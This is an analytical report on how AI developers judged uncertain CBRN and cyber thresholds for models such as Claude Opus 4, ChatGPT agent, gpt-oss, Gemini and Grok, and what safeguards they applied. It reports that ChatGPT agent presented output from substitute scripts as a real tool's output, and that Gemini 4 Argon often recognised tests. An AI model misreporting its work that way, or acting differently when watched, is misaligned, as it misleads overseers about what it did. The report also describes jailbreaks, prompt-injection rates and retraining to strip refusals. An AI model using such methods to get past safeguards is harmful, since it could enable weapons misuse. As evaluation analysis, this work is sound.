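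Opus 4's uplift was just under the rule-out line, one of its virology scores was over the rule-in line, and on three other tests it did not reach the level that would have worried Anthropic. These mixed results were a poor basis for saying either that the model had crossed CBRN-3 or that it was well below it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a TIME interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

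The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. Both of its virology scores fell in the range where Anthropic's own scheme calls for more evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but its policy called for evidence that a model was well below CBRN-3, which a score below the rule-in threshold does not provide. Anthropic went further in the activation report, writing that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. That is hard to reconcile with a score of 63.5% on a task where only scores below 50% count as a rule-out.

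The planning trial gives Sonnet 4 better support. On the narrower reading of the margins, its uplift was at most about 2.5, below the acceptable limit of 2.8. But the participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

All of this evidence is about biology, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed the nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

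### What ASL-3 required

Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to make Opus 4 robust to persistent attempts at misuse and protect its weights against most attackers. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a model would increase the danger most through long, repeated exchanges, because making a weapon takes many difficult steps. The main purpose of the misuse safeguards is therefore to prevent universal jailbreaks, which would let someone extract help repeatedly. They are not meant to stop a user from getting a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

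The main barrier is a set of AI models, which Anthropic calls classifiers, that screen requests and answers. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but are close to dangerous ones. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the harmful ones.

Anthropic tested Opus 4 with and without the new safeguards on tens of thousands of prompts that broke its usage rules. With the safeguards, harmless responses rose from 98.43% to 98.76%. The change was small because the prompts covered many topics, such as ransomware and hate speech, that the new classifiers were not designed to catch. The classifiers blocked every harmful response to the biology prompts, but these were simple, single requests, and a determined attacker would use more sophisticated methods.

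Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, to offer outside researchers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks. The researchers first tried to bypass the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic continued the programme with Opus 4. The bounty and other adversarial testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had found remedies. Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and ran slower monitors that review conversations afterwards. These monitors are more accurate than the real-time classifiers but cannot intervene immediately.

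When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variants of it and trains a classifier on them. The method works less well against attacks that differ from the examples. Anthropic aimed to respond within days to weeks, so its defence relies on an attacker with a working jailbreak needing longer than that to get enough help. Anthropic said it was still unsure how long an attacker would need access.

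Some researchers have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology, so Anthropic set up a process to vet organisations and exempt them from particular classifier blocks. It continued to monitor how they used the model.

To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get temporary approval from a second person. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic described its limits on outbound traffic as preliminary, and expected to tighten them until an attacker already inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. Security staff made up 5.2% of the workforce, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that Anthropic had expected the standard to require.

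ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect the model's weights from theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, activist hackers and states conducting broad, untargeted attacks. It did not require protection against states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) justifies this exclusion by saying that a CBRN-3 model should not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. That is plausible if a state keeps the stolen model for its own use, but less convincing if the state passes the model on or loses it to someone it would help.

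### The security standard changed eight days earlier

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic extended the exclusion to employees with access to the systems that process the weights. It called this "a minor revision" to a footnote. Critics suspected that the company had rewritten the standard to match the security it already had.

How much the change matters depends on how many employees it covers, which the policy does not specify. If ordinary research on a model counts as access, the change could cover a large share of the technical staff.

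Criminal groups often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to its own staff may also be vulnerable to such groups, which ASL-3 is still supposed to stop. Requiring a second person's approval reduces this risk, since one stolen account should not be enough. Anthropic included this control in its ASL-3 programme despite the narrower wording, which suggests that the footnote understates what the company did about insiders.

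Anthropic defended its security standard by arguing that attackers at CBRN-3 would sooner jailbreak the model than steal it. This is a fair point about novices, but the same standard applies at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, and a rival developer or a government would have good reason to steal a model that could do that. Anthropic argued that the dangers at AI R&D-4 do not depend on theft. The disagreement had little bearing on this release, because Anthropic found that Opus 4 was well below that threshold on most tests, and all the researchers it surveyed agreed that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's work.

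The timing also raises a question about compliance. The policy's security requirement applies once Anthropic finds that it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which may be some time before release. If the company cannot meet ASL-3 immediately, it must take interim measures that give the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic's account of the decision does not give the date of that finding. If it came before May 14, the security then in place had to meet the older, stricter version of the policy. It may have done so, or Anthropic may have used interim measures, but outsiders cannot check.

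### The promise to define ASL-4 first

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* separately accused Anthropic of abandoning a 2023 commitment when it released Opus 4. The company's first policy had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before it built a model at the current one.

A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024 Anthropic had redefined each level as a set of safeguards. The spokesperson also disputed that the company could change its commitments at any time, because changes need the board's approval. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The updated article included this reply but noted that the company had also promised "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model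 is approaching the next level, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The update also clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, although its main version history did not highlight it.

Anthropic could have offered another defence, though a weak one. It never found that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, so on a strict reading it had not "reached" ASL-3 and the promise was not yet due. But a developer that cannot tell how dangerous its model is needs to know what the next level looks like at least as much as one that knows its model has crossed the threshold.

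Anthropic's actual reply deals with part of the complaint. CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping a state weapons programme, was in the policy, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it. But Anthropic described its work on this threat as "still preliminary", and the tests reflected that:

- On questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. The test had no clear pass mark, and its makers expected human experts to score only about 0.10. Anthropic took the similarity between the models as weak evidence of safety.
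- On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored below the rule-out bar. On the other two, many answers scored above it. Anthropic found that models could do well on some tasks by looking up published results or relying on what they had learned in training.
- One outside expert questioned the models for two days and found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safety training.

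Anthropic concluded from these results that it could "confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities". It was probably right, since a model that makes critical errors when helping novices is unlikely to transform a state programme. Agreed warning signs with scores attached, which Anthropic had promised in 2023, would have let outsiders check that conclusion. Anthropic addressed the missing ASL-4 safeguards in February 2026, saying it had intentionally left ASL-4 and the levels above it "largely undefined" until it better understood what such models could do.

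### What became of "provisional"

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it promised to keep evaluating the model, but it does not appear to have published a finding on whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

Anthropic came closest to answering nine months later, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. It did not name Opus 4, but it wrote that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds and that it had "substantial uncertainty" about whether they had passed them. Its main example was biology, where its models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and an extensive trial that Anthropic had supported in a real laboratory still gave ambiguous results.

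Anthropic also explained that more research had not settled the matter because laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer then has little reason to go back and resolve the status of an old model. Finding that Opus 4 had been safe under ASL-2 would have saved some computing costs on a model that customers were already leaving, and would have had little bearing on its successors.

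In practice, the ASL-3 designation passed to the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4 that Anthropic released in August 2025. The biology section of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.1 first listed tests for ruling out ASL-4, then "additional" automated tests for ASL-3. Anthropic had been unable to rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4 and was unlikely to do so for a somewhat more capable version using similar tests. The practical question was now whether the new model needed even stronger safeguards.

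In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of the system under which the company had made the Opus 4 decision, and moved the safety levels to an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". The new policy still includes the kinds of protection that Anthropic had introduced provisionally for Opus 4. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists classifiers, access controls and security controls among the policy's protections.

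## ChatGPT agent and the High level in biology, July 2025

On June 18, 2025, four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) placed the models OpenAI had at the time, including o3, below that level. OpenAI had still given o3 early versions of the planned safeguards, and it used the experience to fix problems in its filters and human review.

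OpenAI promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had dealt with the risks, even if that meant delaying a launch or turning off features. It conceded that its tests relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes the goal for the safeguards as "near perfection", with human monitors quick enough to stop whatever the automated filters missed.

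On July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had treated a model as High in biology. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

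OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model over the High threshold. Its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. The argument is sound, for the same reason that developers measure uplift against a fixed baseline. But it also means no single test result put ChatGPT agent at High, so it is hard to say what result would put a later model back below High.

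### What the tests found

For most of its biology tests, OpenAI used a version of the model that rarely refuses, with web browsing switched on.

| Test | Comparison score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Above 20% in every stage |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | 40%, human average | Above, but no better than earlier models |
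| 108 questions on faulty published protocols | 42%, median of 19 PhD scientists; 54%, expert consensus | Best of the models tested, but below both |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63%, scientist at the 80th percentile; 80%, expert consensus | Between the two |

The card's text gives the human scores without explaining which of them served as indicative thresholds. The choice of threshold decides the result on the multiple-choice test, where every model beat the 80th-percentile scientist but none beat the consensus. The virology test could not separate the models, since even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average.

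OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol test, one point above the median scientist. After further work to stop o3 from finding the answers online, its score fell below the median.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, found the clearest signs of new ability. In its tests, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on those that reward searching and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of this kind, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so these scores probably overstate the agent's advantage. The agent also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly and partly succeeded at a simulated task of obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had tended to stop earlier models. It did worse with a biological design tool. When it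 could not run the tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

Partway through SecureBio's testing, ChatGPT agent apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions dropped below o3's. Those scores are weak evidence of what the model could do at full effort.

Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the model. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns help to novices, so this was weak evidence that the model had reached it. In its threat modelling, OpenAI had also identified help to experts as a danger, and it designed its safeguards to cover both groups.

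None of this showed that ChatGPT agent had reached the High level, but OpenAI could not comfortably rule it out either. It had better evidence that the model had not reached the Critical level. Biosecurity and chemistry specialists tried to use the model to design new threats and rated none of the attempts as Critical.

### The safeguards and their tests

On the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI activated the High safeguards for biology. It trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology and passes anything it flags to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans accounts, offers rewards for finding jailbreaks, and planned a programme to give vetted institutions fuller answers.

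OpenAI published test results for each layer. On difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. The first classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. If the layers failed independently, between 2% and 3% of such prompts would get through all of them. Ordinary requests are easier to catch. However, the layers are unlikely to fail independently, because a trick that works on the model may well work on its monitor too.

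That falls short of "near perfection", but it may still be enough, because OpenAI expects an attacker to need help over weeks or months. Someone who sent a hundred of these prompts might get two or three answers but would set off the monitors many times, and OpenAI could ban the account. A universal jailbreak would defeat this defence by getting every answer past the monitors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information such as the monitors' reasoning, found seven that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven, then launched the product before the institute had tested the updated system.

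OpenAI also tested whether novices could get dangerous information from the agent with safeguards in place. People with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On the toxin abrin, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

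The data support OpenAI's conclusion that the agent had no large effect, but the study had too few participants to detect a smaller one. Treating the groups as independent, the difference on abrin was 5.8 points, plus or minus about 9, so a gain of 10 or more points remains plausible. OpenAI also cited the quizzes as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous information bit by bit. An hour is too short to test that, because the expected attacker would keep trying for months.

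The High level also requires stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI listed measures such as access controls, limits on outbound data and programmes against insider threats, but did not claim that together they met its High standard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, noted this omission and added that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

### How the precaution became the default

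OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on August 7. The *GPT-5* system card puts the reasoning version of the model at High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeats the statement about definitive evidence. The February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes that model as "being treated as" High in biology, like other recent models. By then, the biology label was carrying over from one model to the next, and OpenAI's new argument was about cybersecurity.

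This makes sense for a company that runs its own models, because the filters already exist. As with Claude Opus 4.1, similar tests were unlikely to clear a more capable model. GPT-5.3-Codex had the same mixed biology results that OpenAI saw in July 2025.

A precaution becomes a standing classification when nobody expects further evidence to lead to its removal. By that standard, the biology label had become one by the autumn of 2025, and arguably as early as GPT-5. OpenAI's framework has no procedure for ending a precautionary designation, and the company has not said what result would lead it to drop the label or to declare that a model had reached High.

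Users lose little from this, but the label becomes less informative. "Treated as High" covered a model slightly better than o3 in July 2025 and much stronger models later. Readers cannot tell from the label whether a new model is barely at the threshold or far beyond it, and the distinction matters more as models approach the Critical level.

### The open-weight models of August 2025

OpenAI can keep the High label with little burden only while it controls access to the model. On August 5, nineteen days after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

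A High designation would have been almost impossible to reconcile with the open release of gpt-oss. Most of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent depend on OpenAI's servers, where the company can read requests, block answers, patch weaknesses and ban users. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can't add protections or withdraw access once the weights are out. The High level also requires OpenAI to guard the weights against theft, and an open release gives them to everyone. With a precautionary High designation, OpenAI would have had to cancel the release or find safeguards that still work after an attacker modifies the model.

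OpenAI first tested the larger model as released and found that it did not reach the indicative thresholds. This test was not enough, because an attacker could retrain the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff did the retraining themselves. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks.

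Removing the refusals was easy and did not damage the model's other abilities. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, so refusal training would offer little protection against a capable attacker. The biology version improved considerably, partly because it now answered questions it had refused before, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3. Cyber training made little difference.

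Wallace and colleagues caution that they may have underestimated the model's ability, because their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. They left the decision about the risk level to OpenAI's formal process. SAG reviewed the work and concluded that, even after this training, gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open models could do. SecureBio found the retrained model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the leading open model. Other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 during the review, and OpenAI found them competitive with its own model. It concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier of open models, although both the original and retrained versions clearly beat the competitors on one new test of laboratory troubleshooting.

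### Did the result or the cost decide it?

There is some reason to suspect that the burden of a High designation influenced OpenAI's conclusion that the retrained gpt-oss-120b was not High. On all four tests in the table above, that model fell on the same side of every comparison score as ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had designated High as a precaution. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, and in July it had described its earlier models as on the cusp of High, so a model level with o3 was not far below the threshold.

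Outside reviewers recommended dropping the protocol questions from the thresholds because they covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept them, arguing that removing them would leave a major gap. That is defensible, but the retrained model also fell short of experts most clearly at finding errors in protocols. Without that kind of test, it would have been harder to argue that the model was below High.

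OpenAI's treatment of o3 suggests otherwise. OpenAI ran o3 on its own servers, where a High designation would have been much less burdensome, and still classified it as below High. ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on some important tasks, and gpt-oss did about as well as o3 or slightly worse. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied roughly the same threshold to all three models. The retraining study was a serious attempt to find evidence that would have stopped the release of gpt-oss. The outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

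The result probably decided the matter, but the standard of proof should have been higher. If OpenAI underestimates a model it hosts, it can add filters the next day, but it can't add them to weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a reason to require a wider margin below High for an open release, and OpenAI did not say how wide a margin it wanted. It also applied its July argument about small gains less forcefully. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical even if each added little to the last.

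### A laboratory trial seven months later

OpenAI made both decisions without knowing how much its models would help a beginner with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this during the same summer. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

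One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The models included o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But they often received wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

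The trial had only nine successes in total, so the main result is too uncertain to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had sized the trial for expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. To detect a doubling from the actual rate of 6.6% with the same reliability, they would have needed roughly 350 people in each group. They therefore combined the data from all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

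OpenAI has not said how much help counts as "meaningful", so it is unclear what this implies for the High threshold. If it means a fivefold increase, the trial is good evidence that these models were below the threshold. If a doubling is enough, the estimate leaves about a 13% chance that they were above it, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. By the calculation in the first section, safeguards would then be worthwhile if a missed danger were more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio that a biological attack could easily exceed.

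The trial is more reassuring about gpt-oss than about ChatGPT agent. The AI group used o3, which was close in ability to the retrained gpt-oss, and gained little. ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at searching obscure literature, planning and acquiring materials. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, so the trial did not test acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory. They warn against reading their estimate as a worst case. Some participants barely used the AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

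On balance, the trial makes it more likely that the July designation was a false alarm. But it does not show that the decision was a mistake, because OpenAI did not have these results at the time and the safeguards did far less harm than a missed danger would have.

The findings are a poor guide to newer models. Wrong DNA sequences held the AI group back in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since reduced such errors. People may also have become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, six months after the last participant left the laboratory and thirteen days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

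## Google DeepMind's early alerts and xAI's different test

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are slightly below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In principle, the company can therefore respond to a worrying model without saying whether that model has reached a CCL. But two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a Gemini model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for the first time, and the company also made a precautionary designation.

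The model was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on August 1, 2025, reports that the model has "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. Google says it is taking "a precautionary approach" and "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the CCL. The results table lists the CCL as "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached".

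At the time, the CCL described a model that could significantly help someone with few resources to use scientific protocols, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The main evidence came from 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save, and saw substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish their estimates. This evidence was less rigorous than Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which had a control group.

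Other results were mixed. Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on three sets of multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Its longer answers were sometimes precise enough to act on but did not reliably get past all the difficult steps. Outside testers found mistakes that only an expert would notice.

Google launched the model with usage limits and measures to block dangerous answers. An automated system reviewed conversations afterwards and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, who could have users' accounts disabled. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google relied on an attacker needing many conversations. It published no figures for how often its safeguards worked, whereas OpenAI had just published such figures for ChatGPT agent.

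The designation required no new protection for the model's weights, because Google's security already met the level recommended for this CCL. Before launch, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case based on the new safeguards. The card therefore names a body that approved the decision, while the framework names none.

### How Google settled the question

Three months later, the company announced that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the CCL (Google, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Of the three precautionary biology designations in the summer of 2025, this appears to be the only one the developer resolved. The report does not describe the analysis, so outsiders can't tell why the company changed its mind.

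A change in the threshold may explain the different results. In September 2025, between the two reports, version 3.0 of the framework redefined the CCL as enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company called the new approach better calibrated to real-world harm. Under it, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests and showed no significant difference on the virology test. Experts had found that Deep Think gave substantial uplift in parts of an attack, but those who tested Gemini 3 Pro found minimal uplift, mostly in time saved.

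There are good reasons for the change, since a model can know a great deal of biology without making an attack more likely, and a threshold should be based on the risk of harm. Google also considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial in which novices used several companies' models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was probably the trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, which found that the models gave little benefit. But Google describes its estimates of harm as "highly uncertain", and it changed the definition while it was unclear whether one of its models had reached the threshold. Readers therefore can't tell how much of Google's assessment reflects better evidence and how much reflects the new threshold.

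Google DeepMind kept CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even after concluding that the model was below the alert threshold.

The Gemini 3 Pro report also includes a rule for inconclusive evidence. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. The decision includes a safety margin for the limits of Google's tests and threat models, though the report does not give the margin's size. The rule is close to Anthropic's 2025 rule, but it appears in a report on one model rather than in the framework that governs all of Google's models.

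### The cyber alert

In cybersecurity, Google has relied on the alert alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach it, followed by Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro did too, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a site that tracks companies' published terms. Google found that none of these models had reached the CCL.

| Model | Field | Alert threshold | CCL |
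|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Reached | Not ruled out at launch; later found not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber uplift | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber uplift | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber uplift | Reached | Not reached |

For Gemini 3 Pro, this conclusion was based on two sets of hacking challenges. The older set tests single skills, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in that set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Two of the 11 were solved by a shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google had expected this set to become too easy for models and had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved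 none of them from start to finish.

That is useful evidence that the model could not carry out a realistic attack alone, but 13 challenges is a small sample. If they were a random selection of realistic attacks, the model might still be able to solve as many as a fifth of such attacks. The CCL also concerns how much a model helps people, and a model that fails to complete an attack can still save a skilled attacker a lot of work. Google itself warned in August that automating even part of the key skills could reduce the resources an attack requires. Google's cybersecurity experts also reviewed the results before deciding, but the public evidence supports "not reached" less firmly than the table suggests.

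Google keeps safeguards in place after an alert, so a model just below the CCL still gets some protection. But an alert alone does not require the company to make a safety case.

### What Tracked Capability Levels add

In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is "significant but not severe". The framework gives no figure for either word. There are only two TCLs:

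- **CBRN:** The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm.
- **Stealth and situational awareness:** The model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

Before general release of a model at the CBRN level, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and have an internal body accept it. The same steps apply at a CCL, but a TCL requires no safety case and has no recommended security level. At the stealth level, the company periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk uses by its own staff. If that risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

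The stealth level has nearly the same definition as a CCL that the company used until version 3.1, so the company has moved this danger to a lower tier. However, the commitment is now firmer, because the older version was exploratory and lacked the criteria for accepting the risk that the new one includes.

The framework kept the precautionary step when it added TCLs. It still uses alert thresholds for CCLs, and it can be unclear whether a model has reached either tier. But in CBRN, the new tier makes that doubt less important. A model that might enable severe harm will usually be able to enable significant harm, so it will need safeguards even if no one determines whether it has reached the CCL. That determination still affects whether it needs a safety case and stronger security. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the CBRN and cyber CCLs to cover insiders and well-resourced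 criminal groups, so a precautionary designation could now require more than it did for Deep Think.

Cybersecurity has no TCL, so no lower tier applies when it is unclear whether a model has reached the CCL. The model's safeguards then depend on the alert and on the company's judgement about the CCL.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts received it at first, and that Google voluntarily gave the US government early access. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Google's chief AI architect as saying that these experts could use a version "without cyber guardrails".

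A company can also handle doubt about a model's capabilities by restricting access. If only trusted defenders have the model, the company has less need to know exactly what an attacker could do with it. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk. Whether a powerful hacking model without its filters counts as low-risk depends on how well the company vets its users and protects their accounts.

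Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It assesses Argon against both tiers for CBRN weapons and loss of control, but only against the CCL for cybersecurity. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although Argon is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

The newsletter writer Zvi summarises the frontier safety assessment in Argon's model card as saying it "cannot rule out various thresholds" (*Gemini 4 Argon*). By that summary, Argon is closer to Deep Think's position in August 2025 than to Gemini 3 Pro's. Zvi also notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, and that the evidence conflicts on how much this affects the results. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which makes it harder to trust a result that rules out a threshold.

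### xAI measures behaviour

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, starts from a different question. The other developers first ask what a model could do without safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divides the risks into malicious use and loss of control, then links each scenario to things the model might actually do, such as answering a dangerous request. METR quotes xAI's Risk Management Framework as setting out "quantitative thresholds" that the company "may utilize", and contrasts its emphasis on numbers with most other policies.

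xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives examples of such measurements. The model answered 8% to 10% of requests in AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. In AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Safeguards can change these rates directly. xAI found that adding its refusal policy to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, greatly reduced harmful answers.

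Suppose a developer sets a limit of 5% on harmful answers, and its model answers 30 of 1,000 harmful test prompts. The rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%, so the model passes. If it had failed, the developer would have strengthened the safeguards and run the test again. If the result had been too close to the limit to decide, the developer would only have needed more prompts, which are easier to add than participants in an uplift trial.

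This procedure does not use precautionary designations, because every model must meet the same limit, whatever it could do without safeguards. This avoids long arguments about whether a model has crossed a threshold and removes a developer's incentive to underestimate its model's capabilities. It also covers behaviour such as dishonesty, which can be harmful at any level of ability. When the tests are public, outsiders with access to the model can repeat them.

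The main weakness is that a rate doesn't measure how much harm each answer could do. A model that barely understands biology and one that could guide a weapons project would both pass if they answered 3% of dangerous questions, although the second is far more dangerous and needs a lower limit. An attacker can also keep rewording a question. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the attacker would have an even chance of getting an answer after 23 tries.

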